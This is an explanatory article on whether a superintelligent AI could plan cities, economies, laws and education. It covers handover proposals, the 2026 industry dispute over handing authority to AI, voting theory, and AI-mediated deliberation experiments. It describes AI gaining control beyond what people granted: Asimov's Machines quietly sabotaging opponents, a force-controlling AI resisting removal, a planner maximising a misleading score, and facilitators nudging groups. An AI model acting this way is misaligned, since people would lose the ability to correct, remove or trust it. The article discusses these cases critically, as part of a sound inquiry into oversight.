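# Government and planning by superintelligent AI: cities, economies, laws and education

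## What it would mean for a superintelligence to plan a society

Under central planning, one authority decides how a society uses its resources, land or services, instead of many separate owners, councils and buyers. The Soviet Union ran most of its economy this way from the late 1920s until its last years. Smaller versions are common, such as a wartime ministry that rations steel or a health service that chooses where hospitals go. So far the authority has always consisted of people, who can read, remember and work out only so much. Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now expect an AI system to take over this work, and a few of them would welcome it.

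A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A program that beats every chess player does not qualify, and neither does one that proves hard theorems but cannot judge whether a bus route suits the people who live along it. No superintelligence exists. Here, "the planner" means the superintelligent system, or set of systems, that would draw up and direct a plan for what to produce, where to build, which rules to enforce and what to teach.

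Handover is the deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI. Handover and central planning can each occur without the other. A ministry could plan an economy without handover by using a superintelligence only for calculations and leaving every decision to its own officials. A country could also let an AI system act as its final court of appeal while leaving its shops and factories to the market, which would be handover with hardly any planning. The proposals relevant here combine the two in some proportion.

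### Three grades of authority

Proposals to give an AI system a public role differ most in what happens when people disagree with it.

At the lowest grade, the system advises. It drafts a budget or a street plan, and a person or an elected body adopts, changes or rejects it. At the middle grade, the system decides within limits that people set. Its decisions take effect without anyone's approval, but people can overturn them or end the arrangement. Central banks already work on roughly these terms. In many countries the legislature fixes the bank's purpose, the bank sets interest rates without seeking approval, and the legislature can change the law if it dislikes the result. At the highest grade, the system rules. Its decisions are final, including decisions about its own powers, and nobody can take those powers back.

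Three questions help to place a real proposal: who could reverse one of the system's decisions, how long would that take, and could the people who reversed it then manage without the system? A right to revoke is of little use to people who no longer know how to do the work. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an essay from the AI safety community, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. In one of its scenarios, companies and politicians automate AI research and build AI into the military before they have good evidence that the systems share their aims. People might stay in charge for a substantial period after that, while relying on systems they had no good grounds to trust.

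This could happen without anyone choosing it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. In that case elected governments would still meet and vote, and on paper the machines would only advise. The grade of authority written into a statute is therefore the minimum a system has, and its real authority may be much greater.

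### From Asimov's Machines to Amodei's economy

Isaac Asimov explored this gap between formal and real authority in his 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict". Four great computers called the Machines guide the economy of a mid-twenty-first-century world, one for each of its regions, and war and unemployment have all but vanished. Then small faults appear. A steel producer makes too much, a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule, and a mercury mine in Spain produces too little. The world's chief official suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are spoiling the results by disobeying the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, concludes instead that the Machines already allow for disobedience in their calculations and cause the faults on purpose, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. They must protect humanity from harm, and they have worked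 out that humanity now needs them. They do not explain themselves because the explanation would also do harm. Although the Machines formally only give advice, by the end of the story they rule, and the official and Calvin disagree about whether that is horrible or wonderful.

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", one able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A superintelligent planner would be a singleton if it ruled the whole world, but not if it ran one city under a national government. A singleton also need not plan much, since it could keep the peace and leave the rest to markets.

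Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to economics in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He considered how income might be distributed once AI does almost all work better and more cheaply than people, and wages can no longer be the main way of doing it. One possibility was an economy of AI systems that pass resources on to humans. The systems would decide based on "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", as quoted in Mills (2026), *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Amodei said this judgment could derive from human values. He offered the idea as speculation, alongside other options such as a universal basic income. But it describes central planning of who gets what, and the passage leaves open whether anyone could overrule the systems' judgment.

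### Five forms of handover

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest list of possible arrangements in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). According to Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), Alexander first separates two positions that critics tend to conflate. Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as ruler of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost nobody in AI safety accepts it. Handoverism is the view that humans should keep putting their own interests first, and that giving control to aligned AIs (systems that want what the people they serve want) may be the best way to do so. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

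He then names five forms: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh places them in that order on a scale that starts from human control today. The first four names come from political history and theory. The division of powers described below for those four is based on what the names suggest, and Alexander's own version may differ in detail.

Kemalist AI refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. The Turkish army long regarded itself as the guardian of his secular state, and in 1960 and 1980 it overthrew elected governments, had the constitution rewritten and then returned power to civilians. An AI in the army's place would leave elections, budgets and ordinary laws to people, and would step in when it judged that they had broken the founding rules. People keep everyday politics, and the AI decides what counts as a breach. (The name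 would also fit an AI that pushes through a programme of reform, as Atatürk himself did, and then withdraws. Under that reading people keep little at first and more later.)

President Claude puts an AI system, Anthropic's Claude, in the office of president, where it directs the ministries, appoints officials and commands the armed forces. Voters, legislators and judges can still refuse it money, strike down its orders and end its term. The AI therefore has the middle grade of authority over a very wide range of decisions, but only while legislators can follow what it is doing.

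In a Parliament of Angels, lawmaking passes to many AI systems that deliberate and vote. The name probably alludes to James Madison's remark in the *Federalist Papers* that men would need no government if they were angels. Having many members gives some protection against one bad member, but much less if they are copies of one model and share its faults. How much power people keep depends on whether each member answers to a body of voters who can recall it, which isn't clear from the name.

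The Night Watchman takes its name from the "night-watchman state", a phrase that the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle coined in mockery and libertarians later adopted. Such a state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI version would control force and would presumably use it to prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. People would keep control of their economy, their schools and most of their laws. Despite its narrow role, this arrangement may be harder to leave than President Claude, because a system that can defeat every armed challenge can also defeat an armed attempt to remove it.

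Alexander writes that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and godlike benevolence, people should give it one instruction: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) quotes this instruction in order to reject it. An AI given this instruction would decide everything, including how much to leave to people. Alexander's recommendation assumes the AI is benevolent, so it does not help someone who has to find out whether an actual system is.

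The five forms cannot be neatly ranked by how much central planning they involve. The Night Watchman plans almost nothing. President Claude and the Parliament of Angels would plan as much or as little as human governments, which have ranged from Hong Kong's to the Soviet Union's. Only God has all of society to plan, and even God might decide that people are better off with markets. Readers therefore have to judge the scope of such a proposal separately from its revocability, since broad powers that people can withdraw next year may be safer than narrow ones they can never withdraw.

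### The dispute of November 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, this was mostly discussed among insiders. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, did much to make the discussion public with a lecture at Harvard in October. He argued that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, and he urged his audience to reject this "silent consensus". People can share the consensus without thinking that future is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." OpenAI published the essay version, Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, on its website on November 18, with a note that the views were his own.

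The evidence for Ball's account of what insiders think is thin and mostly anecdotal. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the large companies and who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He could see no other way for things to go once superintelligence arrived, and he feared human extinction more. His view is the one Ball describes. Teslo also estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. This is the only available figure, and it is an impression from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, not a survey result. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to two dissenters, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who has disavowed the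 silent consensus, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI.

On November 25 an article by Mills on the news site Axios focused the dispute on Anthropic. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 deck and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The article also collected remarks by Amodei. In a February interview he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he had imagined AI systems heading research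 groups and giving orders to humans. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In a post that Castro quotes, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well. By Castro's account, Amodei's main complaint was that the report had blurred the distinction between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its story, and Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

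His distinction is sound for cases like a driverless car, which belongs to the middle grade because it decides alone, but only on roads that people have opened to it and can close again. It is harder to apply to a planned society, where many of the jobs can pass for tasks. Setting next year's electricity prices and drafting a school curriculum each have a beginning and an end. A government that delegated each such job separately could end up with a planner that nobody had voted to install. Amodei's 2024 passage about AI systems sharing out resources describes governing, by his own distinction, which is one reason some readers did not accept his denial. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Parekh names one of them,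 the co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke in a 2025 interview of a coming "handoff". Lovely (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, that nobody voted for the attempt to build such machines.

Rival executives had meanwhile opposed handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. At the end of the month, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which goes further by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

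All of these speakers had commercial interests at stake. Ball and Altman work for Anthropic's main competitor, and Anthropic was going public that same month. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of commercial and political positioning, saying they were building the same kind of products as his company while talking about human control. None of the chief executives in the dispute publicly defended the highest grade of authority, and all of them are building systems for the middle one. Public arguments for going further come mainly from outside the companies, from Alexander and from the research group Forethought, which has argued that society should aim for a kind of handoff. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than either camp. He thinks most company leaders know handover is unwanted but have no worked-out alternative, and the only stable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

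### How far present systems are from this

Current AI systems are capable enough to make the question serious, but they still fall well short of the definition of superintelligence. Wang wrote his post after an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own everyday work and graded the results by hand. Its report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled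 for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. One employer's tasks are a small sample, and scores of this kind have been rising fast, but the models' preference for their own work is the fault that would matter most in a planner, which would have to recognise when someone else's plan was better than its own.

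### What a planner would have to do

Running a society is too large a job to assess all at once, but a single decision shows its parts. Suppose the planner proposes a new hospital on the edge of a growing city.

A superintelligence planning a society first needs an objective, the measure of success that it has been told, or has learned, to increase. Without one, it has no basis for choosing to spend money on a hospital rather than on schools or lower taxes, or for weighing a year of an old person's life against a year of a child's. It then needs to know how many people will fall ill and with what, how much steel and cement the builders can get, and what nurses know about running a ward but have never written down. Economists have argued for a century over whether any central authority could collect such knowledge. Finally, the planner has to calculate how to divide resources, because steel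 used for the hospital can't be used for a bridge, and every such choice affects the others.

The hospital also needs a site, so the plan has to deal with roads, bus lines, neighbours and land ownership, which are all part of city planning. Buying land from an owner who refuses to sell requires a law and a way to apply it to cases its drafters did not foresee. The people who will staff the wards in fifteen years are in school now, so the plan also extends to education and shapes what people know and perhaps what they want.

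Suppose the forecast turns out wrong and half the beds stand empty, or the beds are full because the planner has been counting admissions as a success. Dealing with such failures requires oversight, the ability to see what a system does and to correct or stop it. Oversight depends on who controls the planner, because whoever can direct a planner of this reach, or keep others from directing it, has more power than any government has had. A society needs answers on all these points before it can sensibly decide how much authority to hand over, at which of the three grades, and whether it should be able to take that authority back.

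## Choosing what the plan should aim at

A planner cannot call one plan better than another until someone decides what "better" means. In the early 2000s, for example, Americans argued over who should receive donated kidneys. The formula in use counted a patient's time on the waiting list and the extra years of life that doctors expected from a transplant. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people, overlooked urgent cases or treated demographic groups unequally. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how public consultations led, over 20 years, to a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised.

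A cleverer machine would have saved only part of that time. With better data it could have predicted how long a kidney would keep a 30-year-old or a 70-year-old alive. But data cannot determine how many extra years for the younger patient would justify letting the older one die sooner. The general point is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reply that there are moral facts, and that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them. Even if they are right, a system could identify those facts without acting on them, and people who could not follow its reasoning would have to trust its account of them. In practice, people have to choose the objective, and they disagree about what it should be.

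### Three groups and one budget

Suppose a city has money for one large project, and three groups of equal size disagree about it. Renters want housing most, then transit, then parks. Commuters want transit, then parks, then housing. Parents want parks, then housing, then transit. In a vote between housing and transit, housing wins by two to one, because renters and parents prefer it. Transit beats parks by the same margin, because renters and commuters prefer it. But parks also beat housing by two to one, because commuters and parents prefer them. Each project loses to one of the others, so the majority's preferences don't identify a best project.

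Whoever sets the order of the votes can then pick the winner. If the council votes first on housing against transit and then on the winner against parks, the city gets parks. If it starts with transit against parks, the city gets housing. A planner that drew up the agenda would have this power even if people cast every vote.

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the general result in 1950. Its usual modern form concerns rules that combine everyone's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society, without cycles, whatever rankings people hold. The rule must also meet three other conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, society's ranking must put that option higher. Society's ordering of housing and transit must depend only on how people order those two, not on where they place parks. No single person's ranking may settle the result regardless of everyone else's.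 Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Awarding points for first, second and third place avoids cycles, but then a change in people's opinion of parks can decide whether housing beats transit.

Arrow's theorem assumes that people rank options honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately studied rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking. They showed that under any such rule, either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting what they want. The renters can do so when the council votes on housing against transit first. If they vote honestly, the city ends up with parks, their last choice. If they pretend to prefer transit, it beats housing and then parks,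 and they get their second choice. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI systems that design economic and political rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) accept that strategic behaviour under ranked voting is inevitable unless a society tolerates restricted options, a dictator or cycles.

More computing power does not remove these limits, because the proofs cover every possible rule, including any a superintelligence might invent. A system that could read people's true wishes without asking them would avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's limit, because nobody could lie to it, but Arrow's theorem would still apply.

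There are ways around this problem, but all have drawbacks. The city could ask people how strongly they feel about each option, on a scale from 0 to 10. Say the renters give housing 10, transit 9 and parks 0, the commuters give transit 10, parks 3 and housing 0, and the parents give parks 10, housing 6 and transit 0. Transit wins with 19 points, against 16 for housing and 13 for parks. But if the parents exaggerate and give housing a 10 as well, housing wins with 20, and they avoid transit, their last choice. Tessler and colleagues (2026) add that the method relies on the questionable assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's.

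Restricting the options also works. With only two on the ballot, majority rule can't cycle and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. The same is true if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer their own ideal. If three voters want to spend 10, 20 and 60 million on parks, then 20 million beats any other amount in a majority vote. But someone has to choose the two options, or reduce a many-sided question to a single line.

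The groups could also bargain and divide the money. A majority vote can't settle the split, because two groups can always agree on a new one that takes from the third. If everyone has to consent, the outcome depends on what each group gets when talks fail, so a planner that could change those amounts could change the outcome. Suppose renters and commuters have 100 million to share, and existing law gives renters 40 million and commuters nothing if they reach no deal. Under the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, they divide the remaining 60 million equally (assuming each group values money in proportion to its amount). Renters get 70 million and commuters get 30 million.

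### When the score rises and welfare falls

Suppose the city agrees on an aim anyway, such as better health. A planner can't observe health directly, so it needs something to count. But a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in money supply statistics in 1975. Hospital statistics can easily have the same problem.

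The hospital has 100 nurses. Each nurse on admissions lets it treat ten more patients a month. A patient's benefit depends on aftercare, and each nurse on aftercare adds a hundredth of a healthy year to every patient's life. The planner's score is the number of patients treated.

| Nurses on admissions | Nurses on aftercare | Patients treated (the score) | Healthy years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
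| 30 | 70 | 300 | 210 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 250 |
| 80 | 20 | 800 | 160 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

At first the score and the patients' health rise together, so most observers would think the score was a good one. Past 50 nurses, the score keeps rising but the patients' health declines. A mediocre manager who got only halfway would do more good than a planner that maximized the score. So a harmless-looking target becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable.

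Counting healthy years instead of patients fixes this example because it has only two kinds of nursing. But a society cares about many more things than anyone has listed, and a planner under pressure to raise its score will take resources from whichever ones the score leaves out.

Sometimes it is hard even to tell whether the objective has failed. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss the AI Economist, a planner that set simulated workers' taxes to maximize output multiplied by equality. It chose marginal tax rates above 50 percent at every income level, and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes, and shared the proceeds equally. Few voters would accept that, but the score doesn't show whether the simulated workers were too unlike real ones, the objective left something out, or the voters are wrong about taxes.

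### Elected bodies and observed behaviour

The familiar way to set an objective is to let an elected government choose it. The British Treasury, for example, gives the Bank of England a target of 2 percent inflation and restates it every year. One number is enough because the bank has one main job. A planner for a whole society would need to know how much of each aim to give up for the others, and legislatures rarely agree on that. They promise affordable housing, green space and low taxes, and leave officials to resolve the conflicts. If an AI system replaced the officials, those trade-offs would be decided by whoever turned the law's words into numbers, possibly the system itself.

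A legislature could also vote on how much weight the plan gives each goal. The planner could publish several sets of weights, each with the plan it would produce, and members could pick one and vote again the following year. Voting every year would make mistakes easier to undo, which is a large advantage, but it wouldn't prevent voting cycles or stop a majority from choosing weights that ignore everyone else.

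A planner might instead infer what people want from what they do, so that they wouldn't have to agree on goals. But a woman who drives to work every day may like driving, or she may have no reliable bus. Tacchetti and colleagues call this an identifiability problem because different wants can fit the same behaviour, and they say predictions can be quite poor once circumstances change. A planner would change circumstances constantly. What people buy also depends on how much money they have, so a system that learned from purchases would give the rich more influence. The planner would also shape the behaviour it was trying to interpret, through its schools and its powers of persuasion.

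As a partial remedy, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that the machine stay uncertain about what people want, treat their behaviour as evidence, and ask or hold back when it isn't sure. This would help when people's behaviour is honest but ambiguous, and less when they know that the planner is watching. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know a system will learn from their behaviour may try to sway it, and that the learning process isn't guaranteed to withstand them.

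### Voting on rules after living under them

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried a method that falls between an election and inference from behaviour. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played an online investment game for money in groups of four. Each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. The players decided how many coins to pay into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a redistribution rule divided it among them.

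Simple rules for dividing the fund had obvious faults. When everyone got an equal share, players kept their coins and relied on what others paid in, and payments dwindled. When players got back what they had put in, plus growth, they paid in more, but the rich player stayed far ahead. A "liberal egalitarian" rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins that they gave. This encouraged the poorer players to contribute, but the rich one gave little.

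The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how recorded human players played and voted, then trained an AI planner to find a rule that would win those votes. They tested it on 2,508 new people, who played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the simple rules, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against the rule that returned each player's own contribution, and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. It also won 62.4 percent against human planners who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they attracted. The AI's rule paid players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they gave, and paid almost nothing to anyone who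 gave less than about half.

So an AI system can find a policy that people prefer to the standard proposals, at least in a game with four players. The experiment avoided most of the difficulties of choosing an objective for a country. Players voted on two rules at a time, so majority votes could not form a cycle. Their wealth came from a random draw, so nobody had earned or inherited it, and nobody could move it abroad. They could not form parties or lobby the planner. They had also lived under both rules before they voted, which citizens can't do with two tax systems. Koster and colleagues denied that their results support "AI government", and wanted elected people to keep control over implementing policies.

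Later work removed some of the researchers' influence. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a version that started from a random rule and, after about seven cycles of human play and retraining, beat strong human-designed rules. A larger follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), changed the objective to maximising players' total earnings. The researchers recruited 4,952 people for games in which a planner lent out resources from a shared pool and players decided how much to give back. In the first experiment, players earned about two and a half times as much in total under this planner as under the best simple rule, with less inequality. The planner stopped lending to players who gave nothing back, but only for a few rounds.

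The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner by rewarding players who gave back while the pool was low and sharing more equally when it was nearly full. A retrained planner earned the players more than this rule did, but left them less equal. Players still preferred the simple rule. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison was a little uneven, because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players under the AI planner only what it was aiming for. A superintelligent planner would have the same disadvantage if its reasons were too complicated to explain. Either way, total earnings were a poor measure of what the players wanted.

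### Letting groups talk it through

Voting leaves out argument, but people change their minds when they hear other people's reasons. Citizens' assemblies, in which a random selection of the public studies and debates a question, have helped make national decisions in several countries. They are also slow, expensive and small. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system built to speed up the process. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

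About five people, who never talk to each other, each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a ranked voting rule picks the winner from these predictions. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes new versions.

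Across the experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. In 75 groups, one member was trained as a mediator and promised a bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time, but these mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. In the main experiments, the gap in support between the two sides of an issue widened by about eight percentage points in favour of one common position. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. However, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

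The researchers also checked whether the statements gave too little weight to minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, people's views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

In a final test, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the British population and held an online assembly over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no reliable link between slanted statements and these shifts, although a test of that size could miss a modest link. The assembly had no expert testimony, which real assemblies include.

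Agreement on a statement is less useful for choosing a plan's objective than it appears. Arrow's theorem applies to the machine's voting rule as it does to any other. For the renters, commuters and parents, the researchers' method would produce a three-way tie. The machine can add new options, such as a paragraph that praises housing near bus stops with a park next door. All three groups might endorse that paragraph, but the city would still have money for only one project. Participants in the experiments also gave up nothing by agreeing. If such statements determined how a country spent billions, parties and lobbies would coach people on what to write.

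*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with each other. Tessler and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that people can endorse a statement that sets out their disagreement fairly. That is a good answer for a discussion, but a planner must also decide what to do next, and a statement of disagreement doesn't settle that.

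Experiments on AI facilitation of group decisions have given mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator chose the correct candidate 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent for groups without one. That task had a right answer, but a choice between housing and parks does not. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) is closer to the planner's problem. In two studies, 879 people discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly improve agreement, yet participants consistently preferred it, mainly because it seemed more inclusive. By the study's measures, participation was no more equal, and the AI steered the groups. If an AI makes people feel heard while nudging them, their approval is weak evidence that the plan's objective is their own.

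AI may be more useful before the discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some of the 1,173 participants first thought through their views with a chatbot instructed not to direct them. Their groups then argued better than groups that hadn't done this, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the benefit was greatest where members disagreed.

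All of these groups were far smaller than an electorate. Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that statements written to please very large groups might become short and bland, and that it is already hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among clusters of tables, so that people can inspect every stage. This remains untested. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people must still read, write and come back, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. But in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), AI agents that replayed human discussions agreed more than the humans had. A planner that consulted such stand-ins could report a national consensus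 that did not exist. Consulting real people has its own bias. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

### What people would want if they knew more

People can also agree on something because they are all misinformed. A town might vote against treating its water because of a false rumour about the chemicals, and few would say that a planner served the town well by leaving the water dirty. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI should have an objective that corrects for such errors. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be (quoted in the entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on LessWrong,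 a discussion site he founded). It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that converged.

Nobody knows how to build this. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a description of the task as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for ordinary programming. Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and thought it had confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a good place to live.

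People's wishes might also fail to converge, however much they learned. Renters would still need housing even if they knew everything about parks. Yudkowsky's answer, also recorded on LessWrong, is that the AI should act only where people's wishes cohere, and elsewhere should keep acceptable options open without trying to decide. This limit is sensible for an AI that could otherwise remake the world, but it is less useful to a planner with a budget, because leaving a site empty while people disagree is also a decision, and it suits some groups better than others.

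The most important problem for handover is that people can't check the answer. If the planner reports that wiser versions of its citizens would want the parks closed, the citizens can't change the result by objecting, because the planner has already attributed their objections to ignorance. A more modest version could be tested. The planner could predict how a random panel would vote on the water after a week with the evidence, and the town could then convene the panel and compare its vote with the prediction. Each correct prediction would give people some reason to trust the next one of the same kind, but little reason to trust a forecast of what they would want after a thousand years of reflection, which no panel can confirm.

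## Gathering the information the plan needs

Once a society has chosen an objective, the planner has to find out what resources are available. For the hospital on the edge of the city, for example, it needs to know which builders are about to finish another job, and how many nurses would move there and for what pay. Economists have long disputed whether one authority could ever know enough of such things, in what they call the socialist calculation debate. The debate began over prices and later shifted to information.

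### Prices, and a board that imitates them

The debate started with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. He imagined a state that owns every mine, mill and machine and gives citizens coupons for consumer goods. People would still swap these goods, so the goods would have prices, such as five cigarettes for a cigar. But the state would own all the steel, so nobody would buy or sell it and it would have no price.

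Suppose builders can frame a hospital with 500 tonnes of steel, or with 3,000 tonnes of concrete and an extra month of labour. In a market economy they compare two bills, each reflecting what other people would pay for the same materials and labour. Mises's planner has only two lists of quantities in different units, and cannot tell which option uses resources worth more to society. Mises concluded that a socialist state could not calculate rationally, however good its officials were.

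The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the missing prices by trial and error. The board tells managers to use the cheapest method and to expand until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. It starts with any price, say 100 for a tonne of steel. If factories order 12 million tonnes and the mills offer 9 million, the board raises the price. At 120, orders fall to 11 million and the mills offer 10 million. At 130, both are 10.5 million, and the board stops. It doesn't need to know why anyone wants steel. In 1967 Lange answered his critics again, writing that a computer could now solve the equations for these prices directly, in under a second.

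Friedrich Hayek questioned where planners would get the numbers for their equations. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that if one mind had all the data, the rest would be logic, and that a panel of experts might hold most scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge that a freighter is about to sail half empty. Statistics lose this knowledge because statisticians must combine items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

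Hayek used tin as an example of how markets cope. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to something else, and hardly any of them need to know why. They benefit from what the mine's customers know without anyone sending it to a central office.

He also doubted that Lange's managers would follow their instructions. Controllers would have to check each manager's costs and then work out what the costs would have been under methods the manager had not tried, according to the Polish economist Jacek Kochanowicz, who summarises the objection in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay.

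Market prices leave things out too. If a steel mill pollutes a river and pays nothing for it, the price of steel doesn't include the damage, and a planner with sensors in the river would know about harm that steel buyers can't see in the price. Hayek was therefore comparing two imperfect ways of using knowledge, and new technology could change which one works better.

### Facts that nobody has written down

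"Dispersed knowledge" covers several problems that technology affects differently. A fact may be unrecorded, or someone may know it but be unable to put it into words. It may not exist until people trade or experiment. Someone may also know it but report something else.

Missing records are the easiest of these to deal with, and Hayek's own examples are out of date. Freight companies now track empty cargo space by computer. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and that by 1991 a computer system was generating each store's restocking orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* (Gmeiner and Harper) describes factory machines that send data over the internet, and phones that record where people go and what they like.

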